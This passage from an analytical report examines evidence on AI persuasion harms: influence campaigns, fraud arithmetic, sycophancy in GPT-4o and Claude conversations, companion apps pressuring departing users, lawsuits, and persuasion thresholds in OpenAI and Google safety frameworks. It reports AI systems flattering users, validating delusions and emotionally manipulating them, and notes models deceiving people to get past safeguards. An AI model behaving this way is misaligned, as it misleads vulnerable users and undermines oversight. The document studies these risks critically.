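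The deeper problem is again the baseline. Suppose that gangs use models in scams that take $4 billion a year, and would have taken $3.5 billion with messages they wrote themselves. The models then add $0.5 billion, but an investigator who found AI in every scam might blame it for the full $4 billion. Investigators can also underestimate the models' effect, for example if models free workers to run additional scams that contain no AI text.

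A model can also increase losses without being more persuasive than a person. In simple terms,

losses = people contacted × share who pay × average payment

If a gang contacts a million people, one in 1,000 pays, and the average payment is $5,000, the gang takes $5 million. If a model then lets the gang contact two million people at the same success rate, the losses double even though the model is no more effective than a human scammer in each conversation. A trial that compares a model with a skilled human one conversation at a time would not detect this increase.

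Models may also prevent some fraud losses. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. The net effect on losses is an open question, and this ratio can't settle it because a single scam script can reach thousands of people. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited.

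### Weak campaigns or hidden ones

The same report judged that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but that such use was not yet widespread and may grow as models improve. That is a fair reading of the cases known when the report came out in February 2026, but undetected campaigns may be different.

If 80 of 100 campaigns were clumsy and 20 were skilled, and investigators caught half of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilled ones, they would expose about 40 clumsy campaigns and one skilled one. There would be more than a one-in-three chance that they caught no skilled campaigns at all. If all 100 campaigns were clumsy and investigators caught 40 of them, the public record would look nearly the same. We therefore can't infer from a long list of clumsy campaigns whether there are also skilled ones that went undetected.

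Some evidence suggests that carelessness leads to exposure. Linvill said the Russians' attempt to save work with ChatGPT had helped get them caught. The operators of the Burke Institute instructed ChatGPT to hide their origins, then asked it for summaries in Russian. More disciplined operators could run a model on their own computers, where no developer sees their requests. Many already spread their work across models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different ones at different stages, so any one company sees only part of an operation.

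Some of the bias runs the other way. Journalists and platforms have more chances to notice a campaign that reaches millions of people, and companies may prefer to publish their most striking cases. Developers can also catch campaigns that outsiders would miss. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Nimmo said that OpenAI could not have linked a set of tweets to articles planted in Latin American newspapers without seeing how the operators used AI.

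Operators' own records can't replace an outside measurement, because people whose pay depends on having influence have a strong reason to claim it. The Russians behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for but had not been involved in. The Iranian operators seem to have used misleading calculations to inflate their results, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

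In June 2026, OpenAI described China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI wants to build. CyberScoop points out that the company is not a neutral party here, but also that it did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. OpenAI graded the campaigns at 1 and 2. These low grades are more believable because higher ones could have helped the company discredit its critics.

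Some methods of persuasion could succeed unnoticed more easily than others. A campaign that uses public posts has to show them to many people, some of whom may be investigators, while a chatbot that talks to voters one at a time leaves nothing in public view. Nearly all the exposed campaigns produced posts, comments or articles, but the strongest experimental results come from conversations. The weak record of exposed campaigns is therefore decent evidence about familiar kinds of AI-written propaganda, but very poor evidence about covert persuasion in private chats.

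### Data that could tell them apart

Investigators could start by estimating how many campaigns they miss. Suppose a developer finds 40 campaigns, a social media platform working separately finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer has found 12 of the platform's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all campaigns, there are about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate of 100 will be too low if both companies catch the same clumsy operators and miss the same skilled ones, so it is best treated as a minimum.

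Random audits would deal with that weakness. A platform would pick accounts at random and investigate each one thoroughly, whether or not it looked suspicious. If one political account in 1,000 belonged to a covert campaign, an audit of 10,000 should turn up about ten. The case that such campaigns are harmless would be much stronger if these accounts were as ineffective as the ones already exposed, but if several had large and loyal audiences, the public record would be misleading. Auditors would have to examine the private data of thousands of innocent people, so platforms would need strict rules about who sees it. A developer could also hire specialists to imitate skilled operators on its own service, without publishing what they produce, and see how many it catches.

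To learn whether a campaign changed anyone, researchers need to know who saw it. Wanless (2020) noted in *On Disinformation* that most of what is known about influence operations comes from social media companies' own data. Platforms constantly test different versions of their feeds on randomly chosen users, so who sees which posts is partly random. After a campaign comes to light, researchers with access to those past tests could compare users who saw it by chance with users who by chance did not. Detecting small effects would still take millions of users, but a large platform has that many.

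Election researchers can look for natural experiments. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti studied ordinary political advertising by comparing neighbouring American counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads. They found that advertising changed the candidates' shares of the vote but had almost no effect on total turnout. Researchers could repeat this with the AI-made ads of 2026, provided that equal amounts of ordinary advertising ran on both sides of the border. Comparing states with different laws is less useful, because the about 30 states with rules on deepfakes in campaign ads differ from the others in many ways that also affect elections.

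Banks and the police probably hold the most informative records on fraud. Chat logs seized from a scam centre could show which messages a model had written and which victims paid, but comparing payment rates could mislead because the criminals may have given the model their easiest targets. Investigators can make a cleaner comparison if a developer bans one gang on a known date, by checking whether that gang's takings fall relative to those of gangs that kept their access. If they don't, either the model added little or the gang switched to another one, and the gang's later messages may show which.

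## Harm in ordinary conversations with chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot can leave a user with a false belief or a decision they regret, even if nobody intended it. A fraudster wants the victim to believe something in particular, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, usually nobody behind the chatbot cares what they decide.

### How approval turns into flattery

In the later stages of training, a model writes answers to a prompt and software gives each answer a score, called a reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the reward may come from users' thumbs-up or down ratings, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, training will reward agreement, and the model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

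How far this goes depends on how much approval counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, then

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When user feedback has a weight of 10%, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering answer scores 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer leads, 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches when the weight passes one third, so a developer can raise it slightly several times with no obvious harm before another small increase puts the flattering answer ahead.

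Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and the company did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

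The checks before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, but the trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the flattery increased. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user data look good.

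### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

The withdrawn update shows that a developer can release a sycophantic model by accident, but it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this question using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

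The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person's values were or what the person did next, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-point scale: none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

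| | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 5,000 |

In the first row, a conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, for example about a government plot, or fabricated information. Claude rarely fabricated anything outright. Much more often, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In a typical case from the third row, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said it hadn't sounded like something they would write.

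The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mostly uses a chatbot to talk about their marriage.

These rates are less precise than they look. The 95% interval for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the model that rated the conversations. That model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" conversation labelled "severe" counts as a success. Other errors lower the figures. The filter screened out about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and people who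 regret taking a chatbot's advice may not tell the chatbot, so their regret would not be counted.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate assumes that the chatbot behaves as Claude does and has similar users. A service with fewer programmers and more people seeking companionship could have a much higher rate.

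The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements, and often regretted it. People apparently give lower ratings for harm they notice, and someone who has just acquired a false belief doesn't notice it. A developer that relies on ratings will therefore miss some of the most worrying conversations.

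The ratings are also limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations over the year to late 2025, but that could reflect a change in who was giving ratings.

The researchers also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts inviting Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model, which predicts what people like, to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did better than raw thumbs-up ratings would have.

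### From a share of users to a number of people

OpenAI has published figures on users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

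ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people in a week. The true number could be very different. OpenAI warns that its system flags some people wrongly and that small changes in method can change the results a lot. It doesn't publish the error rates, but two invented examples show how much they matter. If the system caught 80% of people with real signs and wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 others, the true number would be about 200,000. If it wrongly flagged no one but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be about 1.1 million.

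Adding the three rows together would count some people more than once, because some show more than one kind of sign. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overstate the number of people affected in a year, since many of the same people will appear week after week.

More importantly, these are estimates of how many people show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, which is only one of the conditions that can cause psychosis. In a US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. That survey covered a year, while the ChatGPT figures come from a scan of one week's chats, so the lower ChatGPT figures don't show that its users are healthier than average. They also aren't evidence that ChatGPT is making people ill.

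Estimating harm requires knowing how many of these people got a bad reply. OpenAI reports that an update in October 2025 cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. But it doesn't say how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so we can't tell how many remain. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because its models handled them badly, so neither figure describes a typical chat. The standard for judging replies is also uncertain, since clinicians rating the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

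### Experiments on advice, companionship and goodbyes

Chat records have no comparison group, so researchers need experiments to find out whether sycophancy itself changes people. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, described in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). They randomly assigned people to get sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about a conflict with someone else. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

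People who received the sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. This experiment is the best evidence that ordinary flattery can do harm, because the groups differed only in how the model responded. Its results also fit the ratings in the Claude study. The main limitation is that the researchers asked about intentions soon afterwards and did not check who later apologised.

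Other trials suggest that people do follow a chatbot's advice. In a British trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), about 2,300 people talked to GPT-4o. Three-quarters of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Sharma and colleagues cite a second trial of sustained use that also found no lasting benefit. Neither result suggests that discussing personal matters with a chatbot harms the average user, but an average over a few thousand people could hide serious harm to a handful of them.

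In a 2025 study of emotional use, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

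People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this result drew the most attention. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have just talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, raise a more specific concern because their makers earn more when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 replies from popular apps to users who said goodbye. In 37% of the replies, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

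The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people were up to 14 times as engaged when they got the most effective tactic as when they got an ordinary farewell. The ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who get an ordinary farewell send hardly any further messages. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more likely to say they would abandon the app. A few extra messages are a small harm. But pressuring someone who has said goodbye is a good candidate for process harm even if they leave anyway, and it resembles the "user retention" pattern in automated tests. It isn't clear whether the companies intended these replies or the apps learned them from training that rewarded long conversations.

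### Lawsuits and clinical cases

The worst reported outcomes are deaths and psychotic episodes, which no experiment could ethically try to produce. The evidence about them comes from families, doctors and courts.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, blames his "misuse" of the product. It also claims he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had asked people around him for help without success. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively from the chat logs. The logs it submitted in reply are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account.

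The allegations in *Raine* combine harm from instructions, which is close to operational uplift, with harm from encouragement, which is persuasion. A court could hold OpenAI liable for the instructions without deciding whether ChatGPT changed what Adam Raine wanted to do.

A judge in San Francisco has coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases so that they share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The order was procedural and made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

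| Case | Allegation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide and gave him instructions | Coordinated in San Francisco; OpenAI denies causing the death |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT fed the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | Coordinated with *Raine*; a federal suit over the same deaths has also gone ahead |
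| Habib, Hill and Works cases | ChatGPT led a 15-year-old to suicide and two other people into psychosis | Filed in October 2026 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot | Settlement agreed in January 2026, without a finding on the cause |

Eight American states added their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot's words caused a death.

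Early accounts of a case come mostly from one side. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes 15-year-old Mathias Habib as having no history of mental health problems and says that ChatGPT drew him unprompted into conversations about life as suffering. This account closely follows the claims of his family's lawyers, which a court may confirm but which are still allegations.

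The two lawsuits over Soelberg describe ChatGPT's role differently. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the state suit claims that ChatGPT *convinced* him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", while the federal suit claims that it *validated* his belief that his mother was spying on him. The difference matters because convincing him would mean giving him a delusion he might never have had, whereas validating one leaves open whether he would have acted on it anyway. In the Claude study, most conversations with distorted beliefs looked like validation.

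Doctors have also described cases outside court. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) reported on a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. But she was also taking prescribed stimulants and had hardly slept, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could treat her, but they couldn't tell how much the chatbot, the stimulants and the lack of sleep had each contributed.

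### What one case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that chatbots can encourage delusions. Complete logs can also show the order of events, such as whether the user expressed a belief before the chatbot did. They may reveal a route to harm that nobody had thought to test for, such as long conversations. OpenAI now tests whether its safeguards still work in long conversations.

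A lawsuit over a death can't show how common the harm is, because people hear about the conversations that ended in tragedy and not about similar ones that didn't, and because lawyers pick the cases with the most damaging logs. A lawsuit also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Even a verdict would be a judgement about one person's death, based on the evidence the two sides chose to present.

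A growing list of suicides among ChatGPT users would be expected even if ChatGPT had no effect, or prevented more suicides than it caused. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year, and some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT about how they felt. This figure is rough, since users differ from the world population in age and wealth.

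By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, too few to detect in national statistics. So neither the lawsuits nor stable national figures can establish whether chatbots raise the number of suicides.

### Relief, and a trial that developers could run

People also report that chatbots have saved them. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are also case reports, with the same weakness as the lawsuits. They are evidence that chatbots can help to the same extent that the families' accounts are evidence that chatbots can cause harm.

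Experiments have also found benefits. De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, at least over a week. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used it for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, a much larger improvement than on the waiting list. Researchers had designed Therabot for treatment and staff monitored the conversations, so the result doesn't carry over to a general chatbot used without supervision. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they aren't getting help yet.

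The effect of talking to a chatbot on a lonely or distressed person probably depends on how the chatbot behaves and what the person would otherwise have done. Using a companion app may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than calling a friend. If a developer made its chatbot refuse all emotional conversations, this would prevent some harm and take away some comfort, and nobody yet knows which would be greater.

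Developers could find out much more about these harms than they have, because they already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users before a release. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a developer would need about 34,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one version doubles this rate. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 2.4 million in each group, which is still under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A developer could ethically compare its current model with one that challenges people more, though it should not deliberately give users a more sycophantic one.

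Harm is hard to measure from the conversations alone, because users may confess more strange beliefs to a model that agrees with everything without having formed any new ones, and may just keep quiet about them with a colder model. The developer would therefore also need to ask volunteers from both groups, some months later, about their sleep, their friendships and any treatment they had needed.

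## How safety frameworks and laws treat persuasion

Long before anyone can run trials on that scale, developers have to decide whether to release a model. The largest developers make these decisions under safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the capability thresholds at which they require safeguards. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but developers disagree about whether to include persuasion.

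### OpenAI's first framework

The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could provide persuasion up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore defined the levels of persuasion risk by the human work that a model could match.

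| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or conversation, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
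| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower on this scale with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it rated High or lower. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 as Medium for persuasion. GPT-4o barely reached that level, because its political texts were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of 12 comparisons, but not on average. In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

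The High level was hard to apply because a country-wide change agent might be a party leader or a famous campaigner, and nobody has measured how far such a person would move a stranger's opinion in a 14-minute chat. The Critical level, convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest, is easier to test against evidence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to a leading model, and few of them had much at stake, so the result falls far short of Critical. But the same models beat professional canvassers and elite debaters, so the Medium level's "typical human" no longer describes them well. They belong somewhere between Medium and Critical, and it is unclear from the 2023 definitions whether that means High.

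### The five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework*. The updated framework (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that it could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

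OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but it doesn't say which ones. It mentions the definition of severe harm in the same sentence, which may be a hint. The last column below and the reasoning that follows are this report's analysis, not OpenAI's account.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Yes |
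| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | In part |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the bar | Uncertain |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or for that actor | In part |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can undo | It depends on the route |

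Persuasion by a language model could plausibly lead to severe harm, even if the ways it could happen are unlikely. A covert campaign could tip a close election, and the winner could start a war that the loser would have avoided. A model could also talk an engineer into removing a safeguard that stops the model from helping with a biological attack.

Severity is harder to establish. Fraud is the easiest harm to count, and the FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2024. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 12 times as much. Even allowing for unreported fraud, models would have to make fraud far worse than it is now to cause losses that large.

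The number of deaths could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm more easily, because its definition doesn't require them to happen in one incident or within one year. If the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users rose by 1%, which nobody has shown to have happened, there would be more than 2,000 extra deaths within three years. Persuasion could therefore cause severe harm through a tiny effect on a very large number of people, without anyone planning it.

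Propagandists and fraudsters were persuading people long before 2021, so persuasion itself is not new. OpenAI's wording also counts outcomes that become possible at a lower cost or for new actors, and models have made some persuasion cheaper. Tailored phishing emails, for example, now cost a few cents and no longer take an expert's time. However, the criterion applies to the severe outcome, not to a step towards it, and no study has shown that cheap persuasion makes a new kind of catastrophe possible.

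Persuasion is easier to measure than its reputation suggests, because researchers can directly observe changes in opinions and donations. But they lack a way to use those results to estimate the risk of thousands of deaths. Biology has a similar gap between test scores and real attacks, so OpenAI might have to drop biology too if it applied the words "closely track" strictly.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion depends on what it leads to. Changes of opinion that fade within months, or that a correction can reverse, don't meet it. Persuasion that changes the result of an election could, because a country can't easily rerun the election when voters change their minds back, and so could persuasion that leads to a death.

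Persuasion therefore fails no criterion outright, but it is weakest on measurability and severity. Measurability can't fully explain the decision, because in the same document OpenAI created a second list, Research Categories, partly for risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because outsiders can't fully study them without classified information. Persuasion went on neither list. OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion was unlikely to cause harm severe enough to meet its definition, or that a framework built around capability thresholds was the wrong place to deal with it.

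OpenAI's 2023 framework counted tests of deception and social engineering as part of persuasion, and some of that coverage survived under other names. The 2025 Research Categories include models that carry out long attacks on their own, using social engineering when needed, and models that deceive people to get around safeguards. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could get past a supervisor by persuasion or deception. It dropped the cases in which a campaign or fraudster uses a compliant model to persuade or deceive other people.

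### The dispute over removal

OpenAI's stated reason is that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. OpenAI also pointed to its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

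Some of these measures match the evidence better than others. A record of origin helps people spot a fake photograph, but it is lost when a campaigner copies text out of a chat, and the largest measured effects come from conversations. Investigators have caught real campaigns, mostly ones that posted in public. The Model Spec guides what a model will do when asked, while a capability threshold covers what it is able to do. For tracked risks, OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse.

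The difference matters when someone removes a model's safety training, as FAR.AI did when it retrained GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Adler was happy overall to see the framework updated and was not talking about persuasion in particular, but his criticism clearly applies to it.

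Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected most directly to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he called it the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the 2023 version, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He cites the old Critical level to show what is at stake.

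Mowshowitz is right that society can address persuasion risks while OpenAI also keeps a threshold for them. Governments prepare for pandemics, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. His appeal to the Critical level is weaker as a description of present models, since none comes close to it, but a threshold is meant to be in place before a model reaches it. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the company's argument. Its response called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. This adds little to his case, because chatbots readily agree with the person asking.

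Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach, and might now treat persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators or fold it into its existing rules. On that reading, OpenAI still deals with persuasion, but the most concrete change is that no result about it can block a release under the framework any longer. Under the 2023 rules, a High rating would have stopped a launch regardless of OpenAI's other policies.

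In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company acted after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and another model, Astra, showed early signs of dangerous cyber capabilities. The changes described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* involve monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

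When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 framework, and no replacement appears to have come out since. However, OpenAI has revised the Model Spec. The October 2026 version has five core values, including human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully live up to the document.

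### Google's exploratory threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its own. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but still labels it "exploratory" and calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent".

A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must do so over the course of its interactions with people, and the reasonable result must be "additional expected harm at severe scale". Most of these words narrow the threshold:

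- "Beliefs and behavior" means that changed opinions aren't enough on their own.
- "Additional" means more harm than there would be without generative AI, so a model that only replaced equally good human persuaders might not count.
- "Identified" leaves Google to decide which situations carry high stakes.
- "Systematically and substantially" come without numbers, so an outsider can't work out from a published result whether a model has crossed the line.

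Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone exploits the model to harm others. This excludes a chatbot that flatters its users into bad decisions without anyone intending it, even if it does more total damage than deliberate misuse.

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, and in February 2026 it reported the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The findings rest on experiments like those Akbulut and colleagues ran. These experiments are weak evidence about *additional* harm because they don't compare the model with human persuaders.

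For each threshold, Google recommends a level of security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. For manipulation it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level on RAND's security scale plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google argues that going higher would be very costly and hold back innovation for too little benefit, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other scenarios and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

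Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so its treatment of manipulation is not unusually lenient. It recommends higher levels only for models that greatly speed up AI research. Its reasons differ by risk, though. For weapons, Google argues that the amateurs a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

The argument from social defences is plausible for public propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can answer over weeks or months. The success of corrections in the conspiracy experiments supports it. The argument is much less convincing for private conversations, which outsiders can't see and so can't answer. Fraud can also happen too quickly for these defences to help, because a victim may lose everything in an afternoon.

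### When a weak test favours release

Under Google's rules, a model counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release if its assessment shows that it has reached none of the thresholds. This makes sense if the tests are good, but if a test is too imprecise to detect a dangerous model, the rule lets development and release go ahead without a clear result.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it changes the decisions of at least 10 more people in every 100 than a baseline does. The developer runs an experiment with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points on either side of the estimate. Whether the developer treats the model as dangerous can depend heavily on which of three rules it applies to the estimate.

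| The developer treats the model as dangerous | Chance if the true effect is 12 points | Chance if the true effect is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the whole interval is above 10 | 7% | Almost 0% |
| If the estimate is above 10 | 69% | 7% |
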